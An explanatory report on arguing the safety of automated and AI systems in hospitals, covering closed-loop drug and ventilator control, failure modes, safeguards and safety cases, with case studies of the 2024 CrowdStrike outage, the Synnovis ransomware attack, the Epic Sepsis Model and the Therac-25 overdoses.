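# Safety assurance for AI systems that control critical healthcare infrastructure

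## What hospitals automate and how its safety is argued

Safety assurance means showing, with reasons and evidence, that people can rely on a system without an unacceptable risk of harm. Engineers in aviation, rail and nuclear power have practised it for decades. Hospitals need it because much of their equipment runs for long stretches without anyone touching it. Pumps deliver drugs, ventilators move air in and out of lungs, and other equipment in the building supplies oxygen and electricity. Most of this automation is conventional, meaning it follows rules that programmers or engineers wrote. Hospitals use artificial intelligence (AI), meaning software that has learned its behaviour from data, mostly for advice. There are few documented cases of harm from AI that directly controls hospital equipment, so much of what engineers know about such failures comes from conventional machines.

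### One patient and the machines around her

Some patients in intensive care units (ICUs) have septic shock, in which the body's response to an infection damages its organs and intravenous fluid alone no longer keeps blood pressure up. More than 40% of patients with septic shock die in hospital, according to Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020), in *Artificial intelligence in health care*. Doctors have traditionally tried to keep mean arterial pressure above 65 millimetres of mercury (mmHg), first with fluids and then with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure.

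An infusion pump delivers a patient's vasopressor at a programmed rate. These pumps are common in hospitals, where more than 70% of inpatients receive an intravenous infusion, according to *Theoretical applications of artificial intelligence in smart infusion pump technology* (Mamdani, Walker and colleagues, 2026). A "smart" pump also stores a drug library, a list of permitted doses, and alerts the nurse when a programmed rate falls outside it. A ventilator breathes for the patient and mixes the oxygen she receives. A monitor displays her heart rhythm, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when one of them goes out of range. Her electronic health record holds prescriptions, allergies and laboratory results. In some hospitals the record system also programs the pump, although only 9% to 15% of American hospitals had made that connection by 2021.

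The patient also depends on the building's utilities. Teaching slides on ICU design from Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer centre in New York, list oxygen, air, suction, power and data among the utilities of a room. An air-handling system filters the room's air and controls its pressure to keep airborne infection from entering or leaving. If the mains supply fails, batteries power the pump and ventilator until a generator starts. Engineers use the term operational technology (OT) for hardware and software that monitor or control physical equipment such as air handling, generators and medical gas systems.

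These systems depend on one another. A ventilator needs oxygen and power, and a nurse needs the monitor to know whether the pump is working. Networks have increased this dependence. The Society of Critical Care Medicine's *New Guidelines Proposed for ICU Design* (2025) points out that ICU design guidelines from 1995 and 2012 did not account for staff adjusting ventilators and pumps remotely.

Many automated hospital machines work towards a setpoint, the target value that a controller tries to hold, such as a room pressure or a blood pressure. In ordinary care, a nurse reads the monitor and adjusts the pump to bring the patient closer to the target. Closed-loop control removes that step by using sensor readings to adjust the treatment or equipment automatically. *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023), non-binding guidance from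 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), describes the parts of such a system. A sensor measures the patient, an algorithm compares the measurement with the target, and an actuator such as a pump changes the treatment. The sensor then measures the patient's response, and the cycle repeats. If a patient's blood pressure is 58 mmHg and the setpoint is 65, the algorithm computes a gap of 7 and raises the drug rate by an amount that depends on the gap.

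A thermostat works on the same principle, but here the patient becomes part of the control system, as Lenz observes in *Keeping the Patient in the Loop*. Responses vary between patients, and in the same patient from day to day. Drugs also take time to act, so an algorithm that corrects again before the first correction has shown its effect will overshoot. This kind of control doesn't require AI. FDA's examples include ventilators that adjust oxygen from a blood-oxygen reading and insulin systems that dose from blood glucose, and fixed rules can run either.

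### How much control AI has

AI can be added to this arrangement with three levels of control. AI that advises produces a score, warning or recommendation, and a clinician decides what to do. AI that changes setpoints picks the target and leaves a conventional controller to reach it. For example, it might raise the woman's blood-pressure target from 65 to 70 mmHg, and the existing loop would pursue the new target. AI that acts directly sends its own commands to the pump, ventilator or valve. FDA makes a similar distinction between choosing and pursuing a target when it asks manufacturers to describe whether a closed-loop device determines the appropriate target level for itself.

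An AI agent is software, usually built on a language model, that plans and carries out actions through other programs. It can sit at any of these depths, depending on which programs it is allowed to operate. A product's label can mislead. For example, a sepsis score counts as advice, but it works more like a command if the hospital's software orders antibiotics whenever the score passes a threshold. *Toward Autonomous Clinics* (2026), a review of robots in clinical care, recommends that developers report separately what a system can recommend, what it can carry out, and how far the workflow can run without fresh human input.

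Hospitals commonly use AI for advice. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, analysed responses from 2,203 American hospitals, which the American Hospital Association surveyed between April and October 2025. When the responses were weighted to represent the whole country, 81% of hospitals used some AI. The most common use was writing up notes from recorded consultations (73%), followed by predicting inpatients' risks or the course of their illness (70%). About 54% used AI for clinical decision support and 41% used it to recommend treatments.

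Intensive care shows the same pattern. In *The landscape of artificial intelligence-enabled medical devices*, Freyer, Buch and colleagues (2026) searched American and European sources in mid-2025 and found 36 AI products on the market for ICUs. Of these, 32 mainly assess patients, such as by predicting low blood pressure or checking the position of a breathing tube on an X-ray. No product description in the list mentions controlling a pump or a ventilator. The list may have gaps because European registers are incomplete and the search left out software that hospitals build for themselves and general-purpose devices that do not name intensive care.

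Direct AI control of pumps and ventilators therefore appears to have been rare or absent in intensive care up to early 2026. Mamdani and colleagues, a panel of hospital pharmacists and informatics specialists from the United States and Canada, knew of no AI algorithm in any smart infusion pump. This is expert opinion, not a systematic count, but it fits the device list. Insulin delivery has come closer to direct AI control, since researchers have used reinforcement learning, in which software learns from the results of its own actions, to adapt dosing to the individual. In *The regulation of artificial intelligence in intensive care units*, Freyer, Mathias and colleagues (2026) found no studies of the development or use of AI agents in intensive care.

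Neither the hospital survey nor the device list can show how many hospitals let AI adjust the setpoints of their air handling or power systems. None of the 16 uses in the survey concerned equipment or building control, and the device list covers only medical products.

*Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care* (Żerdziński, Janiec and colleagues, 2025) examined 34 systematic reviews and found no evidence that regulated AI decision support had become part of routine ICU care. Most of the research stopped well before routine use. This seems to contradict the picture of widespread advisory use, but how products reach the market partly explains the discrepancy. Freyer, Buch and colleagues note that a manufacturer can obtain authorisation without a peer-reviewed publication, and that many published models never become products. Hospitals can therefore buy and use advisory tools with little published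 evidence that they benefit patients.

AI that only gives advice can still influence treatment. Habli and colleagues describe a dilemma for clinicians who receive such advice. They can form their own opinion first, in which case the software adds little, or they can accept the recommendation on trust. Accepting it is tempting under time pressure and can lead to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it.

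### How these systems fail

Safety engineers begin with hazards, which are system states that can lead to patient harm, such as a drug running at the wrong rate. For closed-loop devices, FDA traces the harm to too much or too little treatment, over minutes or over the whole period of use. Seven kinds of failure can put a hospital system into a hazardous state, and six of them can occur with or without AI.

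Loss of service is the plainest failure. The pump stops, the oxygen pressure falls, or the records go blank. Hospitals prepare for the loss of their computers with a downtime procedure, a manual way of working that relies on paper charts, telephone calls to the laboratory and printed medication lists. *Misuse of AI chatbots tops annual list of health technology hazards*, from the independent American patient-safety organisation ECRI, ranks poor preparation for a sudden loss of electronic systems second among the hazards for 2026. The top-ranked chatbot hazard concerns bad answers to medical questions, not the control of equipment.

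A wrong output that looks normal can do more damage than a dead screen, because nobody looks for the error. Suppose a nurse programs the woman's pump for the wrong drug concentration. The pump runs smoothly and displays a reasonable number, but the dose is wrong. The drug library may not catch the mistake, because hospitals often set its limits wide to reduce alarms, as Mamdani and colleagues explain, and a harmful rate can fall within them. An AI risk score has the same weakness to a greater degree, since a mistaken 12% looks exactly like a correct one.

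Bad sensor data can cause a system to act wrongly even when its software works correctly. FDA gives the example of oxygen treatment for newborns. The device needs to track oxygen in arterial blood, but continuous blood sampling may be impossible, so it relies on a clip-on pulse oximeter that estimates the level through the skin. Oximeters can lose accuracy at low oxygen levels, when the baby most needs a correct reading. FDA adds that a sensor accurate enough for a stand-alone monitor may not be accurate enough for a closed loop. A nurse who sees an odd value on a monitor can check the clip before doing anything, while a closed loop may act on the value at once.

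Drift after conditions change is the one failure in this group that is especially a problem for AI. A learned model reflects the patients, drugs and record-keeping in its training data. When the hospital adopts a new treatment guideline or starts to admit a different mix of patients, the model's accuracy can fall even if its code hasn't changed. Freyer and colleagues list this as an obstacle to AI in intensive care, where a small shift in performance can have clinical consequences. Conventional equipment has a milder version of the problem when sensors slip out of calibration.

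In a common-cause failure, one fault defeats several supposedly independent safeguards at once. If two safeguards each fail once in 1,000 occasions and their failures are independent, both fail together once in a million occasions. If a tenth of those failures instead come from a shared cause, such as the loss of a common power supply or a faulty software update, both fail together about once in 10,000 occasions. That is a hundred times as often, even though each safeguard is as reliable as before.

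A failed takeover by staff occurs when the automation gives up control, or should, and nobody takes over in time. FDA lists several reasons. People watch a reliable machine less closely. They lose track of the patient's condition because the device has been making the decisions, and over months they lose their own skill. Alarms are meant to regain their attention, but there are so many that staff stop responding. Mamdani and colleagues cite an ICU study that found 45.5 alarms per patient per hour. Pumps produced 9.6% of them, and only 7.6% of the pump alarms were genuine. At those rates, a nurse would hear four or five pump alarms per patient each hour, with a genuine one roughly every three hours.

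An attacker can deliberately cause any of the other failures. They can shut down the records system, falsify a sensor reading or change a dose limit, and can choose a time when the ward is short of staff. Independent safeguards give less assurance against attack, because the attacker is looking for a weakness the safeguards share. Old devices that no longer receive security updates make such weaknesses easier to find, and ECRI ranks these devices eighth on its 2026 list of health technology hazards.

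### Safeguards and the people who use them

An interlock is a device or circuit that blocks a dangerous action whatever the main controller commands. On the woman's pump, it might be a separate chip that slows the motor when it exceeds a fixed rate. An interlock's value depends on how simple it is and how little it has in common with the main controller.

Separation means designing the whole system so that a fault in the AI component cannot disable or corrupt the controls that keep patients safe. Suppose an AI program recommends oxygen settings to a ventilator. If the ventilator delivers breaths and sounds its low-pressure alarm from its own processor, the program can crash or send nonsensical settings without affecting either function. If the program and the ventilator's controls ran on one computer, a full memory or a bad update could stop both the recommendations and the breaths.

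A safe state is a condition in which a system can be left without immediate danger when something goes wrong. An X-ray machine can be switched off. A ventilator or the vasopressor pump has to keep running, since the woman's blood pressure could collapse within minutes of the drug stopping. Such machines need a fallback mode, a simpler mode that the system enters when it detects a fault or leaves its approved limits. The pump might hold its last accepted rate and call the nurse, which is reasonable for a short while but becomes dangerous as the woman's condition changes. FDA warns that a mitigation that is safe for one group of patients may not suit another. A nurse who believes that the loop is still running will not take over from it, and FDA asks for displays that make the current mode obvious.

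Hospital staff use "override" for two different acts. In a human override, a person cancels or replaces an automated action. For example, a nurse notices that the loop is raising the dose because a tube to the pressure sensor has kinked, and she sets the rate by hand. In a safeguard bypass, a person skips a check that the machine would have applied. For example, the pump warns that a rate is outside the library's limits, and the nurse confirms it anyway. Mamdani and colleagues follow the field's usual terminology and use "overrides" for cases where staff bypass limits.

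An override protects the patient from the machine, so designers should make it quick and obvious. A bypass removes a protection, so there is good reason to slow it down and record it. Hospitals cannot forbid bypasses entirely, because some patients need doses outside the standard range and a locked control can kill a patient in an emergency. Staff also need enough freedom to improvise when technology fails, a point that *AI Interventions to Alleviate Healthcare Shortages and Enhance Work Conditions* (2025) makes specifically about intensive care.

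### What a safety case looks like

Because a list of safeguards does not show that a system is safe, many industries use a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into three elements. A claim is a statement that can be true or false. Evidence is a trustworthy fact, such as a test result. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim.

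In an invented example, a manufacturer wants to let an AI component set the woman's vasopressor rate. Freyer, Buch and colleagues list no such product. The top claim would be that the pump is acceptably safe for adults with septic shock in a staffed ICU. Two of the smaller claims supporting it might be the following.

| Claim | Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A fault in the AI component cannot push the dose above the prescribed maximum. | A separate limiter in the pump refuses any higher rate, whatever the AI component commands. | Inspection of the circuit; 3,000 excessive test commands, all refused. |
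| A fault in the AI component cannot leave the patient without the drug. | If commands stop or become invalid, the pump holds its last accepted rate and alerts a nurse, who takes over. | Tests with the AI component switched off; timed takeovers by nurses in a simulated ward. |

Laying out the case this way lets a reviewer challenge its specific claims. Three thousand refusals in a row support, with 95% confidence, a failure rate below about 1 in 1,000, and only for commands like those in the test. The reviewer would also ask where the limiter gets its maximum. If the limiter and the AI component both read the drug's concentration from the same library, one wrong entry affects both, and the argument from separation fails. The takeover times come from nurses who knew they were in a simulation. FDA recommends that manufacturers running clinical studies record how users respond when real faults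 occur and the device enters its fallback mode.

Evidence can also be sound but come from a different system. In an example from FDA, researchers test a dosing rule with one adjustment an hour, and a manufacturer then builds it into a device that adjusts more often. Although the rule is the same, the study no longer fully supports the claim, and the manufacturer has to consider how the faster pace affects patients.

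The method is even harder to apply to AI. A traditional safety case, as Lee and colleagues describe it, assumes a written specification and a design that does not change after engineers validate it. Developers of modern AI discover much of what a model can do only after training it. They often have no agreed right answer to test against, so they instead show that the model does no worse than current practice. A model from an outside supplier may also change without the hospital's knowledge. Habli and colleagues add that a clinical AI tool changes how people around it work, which can invalidate the assumptions in its safety case. They argue for a dynamic safety case, which developers keep revising with data from actual use.

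Lee and colleagues concede that older safety cases already deal with probabilities and human operators, so the break from them is not total. Regulators have mostly authorised "locked" models, which do not learn after approval. Locking prevents a model from changing itself, but does not address changes in the ward where it is used.

Separating the limiter from the AI component makes the safety case easier to argue, because the claim about the maximum dose depends on the limiter and nobody needs to explain how the AI component reaches its decisions. But the limiter does not protect against a dose that is under the maximum and still wrong for the patient at that time, so the manufacturer also needs clinical evidence about the AI component. In 2020, when Habli and colleagues examined the AI Clinician, an experimental program that recommends fluid and vasopressor doses in sepsis, its developers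 had tested it only on the records of past patients.

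## The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 and hospitals without their computers

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers' Windows computers, including those in hospitals. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* reports that more than 8 million computers crashed and restarted repeatedly. Healthcare Brew's *Checking in on Mass General Brigham two years after the CrowdStrike outage* reports that 45,000 computers crashed at Mass General Brigham, the largest health system in Massachusetts, and that its staff switched to paper. Neither an attacker nor AI caused the fault. The outage was a very large common-cause failure, and it shows that a spare computer helps little when it runs the same software as the one it replaces.

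### How one file stopped the computers

CrowdStrike's product, Falcon, monitors a computer for signs of attack. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system. An error there stops the whole computer, whereas an error in an ordinary program usually closes only that program.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) describes two ways the company updates Falcon. CrowdStrike ships new code in full releases, which go through long testing, including Microsoft's certification tests. Between releases, it sends small files of matching rules that describe new attack techniques. It treats these files as configuration data, not code, and in July 2024 it did not roll them out in stages. The rules are separate from Falcon's machine-learning models.

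The fault dated from February 2024, when CrowdStrike released a version of Falcon with a new type of rule. The definition of this type listed 21 input fields, but Falcon's code supplied only 20 values. The mismatch had no effect for months because every rule of this type had a wildcard, which matches any value, in the 21st field, so the software never looked up the missing value. CrowdStrike's 12 automated test cases also had a wildcard there.

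One of the rules sent on 19 July was the first to require a specific value in the 21st field. The company's checking program approved it because that program was also written for 21 inputs. On customers' machines, Falcon tried to read a 21st value past the end of a list of 20, reached invalid memory and crashed Windows.

Restarting the computer did not help, because the faulty file was still on the disk and Falcon loads early in start-up to catch malicious software that also starts early. CrowdStrike reports that about 99% of its Windows installations were back online by 29 July, ten days after the outage began.

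### Why the spare machines failed too

A hospital can keep a standby server ready in case its main records server fails. This works well against a broken disk, since two disks rarely break on the same day. It gave no protection in July 2024 if both servers ran Windows with CrowdStrike's Falcon software and had received the faulty update, because the update crashed both and would have crashed any further standby with the same setup.

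If each server fails once in 1,000 occasions and the failures are independent, adding a third server to a pair makes losing all of them a thousand times less likely. But if a tenth of the failures come from a shared cause, as in the earlier example of two safeguards, three servers fail together about as often as two, so the third adds cost but almost no safety.

A hospital's safety case might claim that patient records stay available when a server fails, and cite as evidence that technicians unplugged the main server 50 times and the standby took over every time. Those tests are good evidence about hardware faults, but they have no bearing on a software fault that both servers share. To support the wider claim, the hospital would have to list everything the two servers have in common, such as the operating system, the security software, the login service and the companies that update them.

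A standby server protects against a shared fault when it differs from the main server. A standby running another operating system would have avoided this Windows crash, and so would a Windows standby that received its rules a day after the main server. CrowdStrike has since begun releasing rules in stages, starting with a small group of machines, and lets customers choose when and where updates arrive. Hospitals can therefore set their standby servers to update after their main ones.

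Delaying the rules also leaves machines exposed for longer to new kinds of attack, which the rules are meant to stop quickly. Delaying them only on the standby servers seems a reasonable compromise, since the main servers stay up to date.

A hospital may separate an AI component from a critical control by running them on different computers, but then install the same security software on both. If that software runs in the kernel, as Falcon does, a fault in it can stop the AI component and the critical control together.

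### What the hospitals lost

In Healthcare Brew's *Hospital services shut down following CrowdStrike outage* (2024), John Riggi, the American Hospital Association's cybersecurity adviser, said on the day of the outage that some hospitals had noticed little or nothing. He said others had disruptions to communications, outside suppliers and medical technology, though he did not say which technology. Some delayed or cancelled procedures or diverted patients.

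In July 2025, researchers published a national estimate in the journal *JAMA Network Open*. Fierce Healthcare's *CrowdStrike IT outage disrupted digital services at hundreds of hospitals, study estimates* (2025) gives the method and main counts. The researchers checked at regular intervals, from outside the hospitals, whether internet-facing systems responded. They chose organisations that used the Epic record system and had at least one public connection point of a standard type that record systems use to exchange data. They counted a disruption if a hospital's internet address or connection point did not respond on 19 July.

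They found disruptions at 759 of 2,232 hospitals, or 34%. Scans of internet addresses alone picked up 460 of these, checks of the connection points alone picked up 206, and both methods picked up the remaining 93. Across the hospitals, 1,098 separate services had gone silent:

| Type of service | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Patient-facing | 239 | Imaging platforms, portals where staff view patient data, appointment portals |
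| Hospital operations | 169 | Email, staff scheduling, security cameras |
| Research | 58 | |
| Unclassified, or not relevant to the hospital's ongoing services | 632 | Test systems, medical education websites |

Many services recovered within six hours, and 43 were down for more than 48 hours.

CrowdStrike called the analysis "junk science" and objected that the researchers had not checked with the hospitals whether the unresponsive systems ran Windows, had Falcon installed or were actually down. The researchers acknowledged that systems can fail to respond for other reasons. The figure of 759 is therefore uncertain, but the broader finding that many hospitals lost services is less in doubt, because numerous health systems confirmed interruptions at the time.

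The count could also be too low because the researchers had difficulty measuring services behind firewalls or in the cloud, and a scan from outside would normally miss the computers on a ward. A hospital could therefore lose every bedside workstation and still appear unaffected if its public systems kept responding.

The researchers measured lost services, not patient harm. A four-hour imaging outage might delay the diagnosis of a stroke, or nobody might need imaging in that time. For the woman with septic shock, a pump with its own processor would have kept running at its programmed rate. But her doctors might have lost access to her laboratory results and the list of her other drugs, which they needed to judge whether that rate was still right.

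### Evidence of harm from ransomware

Attacks with ransomware, malicious software that locks an organisation's data until it pays, provide better evidence about harm. On 3 June 2024 the Russian criminal group Qilin attacked Synnovis, which runs laboratories for hospitals and family doctors in south-east London. The attack disrupted more than 10,000 appointments and led two hospital trusts to postpone 1,710 operations, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Patient Death Linked to NHS Cyber-Attack*.

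Synnovis was a shared supplier, so one attack reached many organisations. Patient Safety Learning (2025) records that a later review of harm covered three hospital trusts, family doctors in six boroughs and two mental health trusts. A hospital's own standby servers could not help, because the service that failed was the laboratory's. The hospitals also depended on Synnovis to find out what the attackers had stolen. Synnovis took nearly 18 months to complete its investigation and begin informing them, according to Computer Weekly's *Scale of Synnovis breach widens as Essex NHS Trust comes forward*.

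In June 2025 one of the trusts, King's College Hospital, confirmed that a patient had died unexpectedly during the attack. Its safety investigation identified "a number of contributing factors", including a long wait for a blood test result (The Record, *Ransomware attack contributed to patient's death, says Britain's NHS*). This is fairly strong evidence that the attack contributed to the death, because the investigators reviewed the patient's care in detail and a hospital has little reason to invent such a link. It does not show that the patient would have lived if the result had arrived on time. The trust shared the findings with the family, but in its public statement it did not name the other factors or say how much each contributed.

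In October 2026, Infostart's *Először felelhet egy hacker emberölés miatt* (2026), a Hungarian news report based on BBC coverage, made the stronger claim that the patient died because of the attack, and added that British police were considering a homicide investigation. German police were holding a 28-year-old Russian man accused of being a senior member of Qilin, but Germany had sought him over the extortion of a logistics company, not over Synnovis. Neither the possible investigation nor the man's detention adds medical evidence about the cause of death.

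The best estimate of how much ransomware raises the risk to patients comes from *Hacked to Pieces?* (2023), a working paper by the health economists Claire McGlave, Hannah Neprash and Sayeh Nikpay. They linked a database of ransomware attacks on hospitals to claims from Medicare, the US federal insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over. The number of patients treated fell by 17% to 25% in the first week of an attack and recovered within three weeks. Among patients who were already in hospital when an attack began, deaths in hospital rose by 35% to 41%. A rise of that size would take a death rate from 3 in 100 to a little over 4 in 100.

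The focus on patients already in hospital makes the result more convincing. A hospital under attack turns ambulances away, so the patients who arrive during an attack may be more or less ill than usual. Patients admitted beforehand came in under normal conditions, so a sudden rise in their deaths is harder to attribute to a change in the mix of patients. However, the economists could not assign attacks at random, and the hospitals attacked may differ from others in ways that affect deaths. The result also covers only Medicare patients and does not identify which lost service caused the additional deaths. It is good evidence that ransomware attacks increase deaths on average, but weaker evidence for the exact size of the increase.

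It would be wrong to apply the same percentage to the CrowdStrike outage, because many hospital services came back within hours, while the attacked hospitals took weeks to return to normal. Attackers may also steal or destroy data, which a faulty update of this kind does not do.

### What a downtime procedure must supply

ECRI ranked unpreparedness for "digital darkness", a sudden loss of access to electronic systems and patient information, second among its yearly hazards. It chooses these hazards using incident investigations, reporting databases and its own tests of devices. The ranking is therefore an expert judgement about what hospitals should fix, and does not estimate how many patients have been harmed.

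A downtime procedure has to replace everything the computers did, and much of that is easy to overlook until it is gone. Electronic records prompt a doctor for every part of a drug order, while the old paper forms at Mass General Brigham had a blank space for the order. Paul Biddinger, who is responsible for preparedness there, told Healthcare Brew that perhaps half of the workforce had never really worked on paper, a figure he called a "guesstimate". After the outage, the health system added boxes to the forms for the drug, dose, concentration, time and conditions for withholding it.

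The box for concentration is important because the woman's doctor orders her vasopressor as a dose, but the pump delivers a volume of fluid per hour. The nurse needs the concentration to convert one into the other, and if the order leaves it out, the nurse has to find out or guess.

Staff also need to know each patient's current drugs and allergies. Mass General Brigham keeps a "business continuity" computer in each clinical area, which regularly saves copies of critical records to its own disk. It also holds order sets, the standard lists of instructions for particular conditions, such as labour. These computers help when the network fails, but the July 2024 fault crashed individual computers and could have crashed a continuity computer running Windows and Falcon too. To protect against both kinds of failure, a hospital needs some copies that share nothing with its main computers. A drug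 list printed at each change of shift would do, although it goes out of date as soon as a prescription changes.

Staff then have to get results from the laboratory to the ward. A technician usually telephones the doctor, but Biddinger explained that this fails because a hospital does thousands of tests a day. At two minutes a call, 3,000 results would take 100 hours of telephone time every day, and each call would also occupy a doctor or nurse. Mass General Brigham has worked on having runners carry written results round the building. A downtime plan therefore needs extra people to deliver results, as well as forms.

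After the computers return, staff must copy what they wrote on paper into the electronic record. Until they finish, the record is incomplete but looks normal. A nurse who relies on it could repeat a dose that a colleague gave an hour earlier and noted only on paper.

Downtime procedures decay because hospitals rarely use them. Experienced staff leave, and their replacements have only ever worked with electronic records. Drug lists and telephone numbers go out of date without anyone noticing. Reliable computers make this worse, since each year without an outage is another year without practice. (Clinicians can lose skill in treatment itself in much the same way, a problem that returns with the autonomous infusion pump.)

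ITPro's *Hospital cyber attacks are increasingly hitting patient care* (2026) reports a survey by the market-research company Black Book of 284 people who buy cybersecurity for European hospitals. A quarter reported a full clinical simulation of downtime within the past year. Another 32% said that their organisation had never held one or had only talked through a scenario, or that they did not know when the last exercise was. Of all respondents, 59% were confident that their hospital could run safely without its main electronic records for 24 hours, 32% for 48 hours and 14% for 72 hours.

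These answers measure confidence among buyers of security products, and nobody tested whether the hospitals could cope. Nurses and doctors might answer differently. Still, the drop after the first day is plausible, because paper records waiting to be entered pile up and the extra staff need rest. A plan that lasts 24 hours would have covered many of the services lost in July 2024, but not a ransomware attack that takes three weeks to overcome.

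Hospitals can also make outages less likely by controlling changes to their systems. Mass General Brigham now tests upgrades more strictly and schedules them precisely. It can do this only for changes it controls, and suppliers own and update much of a hospital's software.

### Whether shared AI creates the same exposure

Hospitals that buy the same AI model, or run AI through the same cloud service, share a component, as Falcon's customers did. *Healthcare AI as Critical Digital Health Infrastructure* (Lipskiy and Flowerday, *Future Internet*, 2026) argues that widely used clinical AI now belongs to hospitals' critical infrastructure for this reason. One flawed model, changed alert threshold or bad update could affect many hospitals at once, while each hospital sees only its own part of the problem. The argument is conceptual and builds on two earlier studies of AI that gave advice. Neither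 study concerned an outage or AI that controlled equipment.

The more relevant example is the Epic Sepsis Model, a risk score that Epic, a supplier of electronic record systems, distributed to many American hospitals. Wong and colleagues tested it on 38,455 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019 at Michigan Medicine, a university health system. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of these stays, and the model found 33% of the cases. It raised alerts in 18% of all stays, but only 12% of those alerts were correct, so staff had to assess about eight patients to find one with sepsis. The model scored 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking of patients by risk. The company's documentation reported scores of 0.76 to 0.83.

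Lipskiy and Flowerday treat this as a common-cause problem, since every hospital that adopted the model took on the same design and untested accuracy claims. The hospitals did share that exposure, but a test at one health system cannot show that the model failed in the same way elsewhere. Lipskiy and Flowerday also cite a 2026 study of the model's second version at several institutions, which found better results overall but substantial variation between institutions. Falcon's fault crashed Windows wherever the faulty rules ran, whereas a learned model can do well in one hospital and badly in the next because its accuracy depends on local patients and record-keeping.

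Their other, clearer case is a model that Zech and colleagues trained to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays from two hospital systems. On the same scale, it scored 0.931 on images from those two systems and 0.815 on images from a third. Much of its apparent skill came from recognising which hospital had produced an image, which helped because pneumonia was far more common at one than at the other (34.2% of images against 1.2%). This is strong evidence that an AI model can fail when it moves to a new hospital, but it gives little support to the idea that many hospitals would fail together.

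An AI failure most closely resembles the CrowdStrike outage when a shared AI service stops. If 200 hospitals send their data to one cloud service and it goes down, they all lose the model at the same moment. A second connection to the same service would not help, just as a second server with the same faulty file would not. The harm depends on what the hospitals used the model for. At Michigan Medicine, the sepsis model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics, about 7% of all the sepsis cases. Without the model, those warnings would have been missing, but nobody knows how many of the patients they helped. Losing such a tool for a day would matter much less than losing the laboratory results. Losing an AI service that sets a drug rate could be dangerous within minutes, unless the pump has its own fallback mode.

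Wrong advice from a shared model is harder to notice than a crash. Hospitals knew about the July 2024 failure as soon as their screens turned blue. Outside researchers discovered the sepsis model's weakness by comparing its scores with patients' outcomes. A bad update to a shared model could therefore remain in use at many hospitals for months, and staff would not know to start their downtime procedures.

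Lipskiy and Flowerday propose that hospitals test shared models on their own patients before using them and that groups of five to ten health systems pool their monitoring data. They also want hospitals to decide in advance who can pause a model or return to an earlier version, which becomes harder with AI agents that act through other programs. They acknowledge that nobody has tried the pooled monitoring, and its cost and legal basis are open questions. Their simplest recommendation is that each hospital list all its AI systems, recording each one's supplier, what it connects to and what staff would use in its place. The hospital could then work out before an outage which tools it would lose at the same time.

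## Therac-25, a radiation machine whose safety checks were moved into software

The Therac-25 was a cancer treatment machine of the 1980s. The computer that controlled its radiation beam also ran most of the checks meant to stop a dangerous beam, so one fault could affect both, much as one fault stopped many computers in the CrowdStrike outage. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machine gave massive overdoses to six patients. It contained no AI, and one programmer had written its software over several years.

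The standard account is *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993). Leveson and Turner worked from lawsuits, letters and regulators' files, and could not get detailed information about how the manufacturer developed and tested the software. Their account therefore explains what went wrong in the machine better than it explains how the faults got there.

### The machine and the six overdoses

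The Therac-25 treated shallow tumours with a beam of accelerated electrons. For deeper tumours, it fired the electrons at a target to produce X-rays, and a cone-shaped filter then evened out the X-ray beam. The filter absorbed so much of the beam that X-ray treatment needed an electron current about 100 times stronger than electron treatment did.

A turntable moved the equipment for each type of treatment into the beam's path. X-ray treatment used a target and filter, and electron treatment used magnets that spread the beam. A third position held a mirror and a light, which staff used to line up the patient while the beam was off. If the strong beam came on with the turntable in the wrong position, it was still concentrated when it reached the patient.

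Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company, installed eleven Therac-25 machines, five in the United States and six in Canada. A typical single treatment delivers about 200 rads (the rad is an older unit of absorbed radiation). A dose of 500 rads to the whole body kills about half of the people who receive it. The overdoses were far larger, though they hit smaller areas of the body.

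| Date and place | Estimated dose (rads) | What happened to the patient |
|---|---|---|
| June 1985, Marietta, Georgia | 15,000–20,000, once or twice | A woman of 61 lost a breast and the use of her shoulder and arm. |
| July 1985, Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000–17,000 | A woman of 40 died of her cancer in November. Had she lived, the radiation damage would have required a hip replacement. |
| December 1985, Yakima, Washington | Unknown, but much lower than at Yakima in 1987 | A woman needed skin grafts and survived with scarring and minor disability. |
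| March 1986, Tyler, Texas | 16,500–25,000 | A man lost the use of his left arm, both legs and his voice, and died of complications five months later. |
| April 1986, Tyler, Texas | Up to 25,000 | A man died three weeks later with radiation injuries to his brain. |
| January 1987, Yakima, Washington | 8,000–10,000 | A man who already had terminal cancer died in April of complications from the overdose. |

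The doses are uncertain, because clinics that later reproduced the faults measured very different amounts.

### An edit that took less than eight seconds

In March 1986, an experienced operator in Tyler typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electrons, a common slip because most treatments used X-rays. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter, pressed return several times to accept the other values, and started the beam. The screen showed the treatment she wanted, but the machine fired a beam of X-ray strength without the X-ray equipment in place.

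The cause was a race condition, an error that depends on the order in which parts of a program running at the same time do their work. AECL described the sequence to FDA, and Leveson and Turner explain it roughly as follows:

1. The program stored the operator's "x" in memory that several routines shared.
2. One routine read the entry, looked up the beam settings for X-rays and began to set the machine's bending magnets, which took about eight seconds.
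3. The operator changed the entry to "e" within those eight seconds. The routine should have looked for edits throughout, but a programming error made it stop looking after the first of several short delays.
4. A separate routine read the new entry and moved the turntable to the electron position.
5. The first routine finished and found a marker that meant data entry was complete. The marker recorded only that the cursor had reached the bottom of the screen at some point, even if the operator had since moved it back up.
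6. The operator started the beam. Its settings were for X-rays and the turntable was set for electrons, and the software apparently had no check that compared the two.

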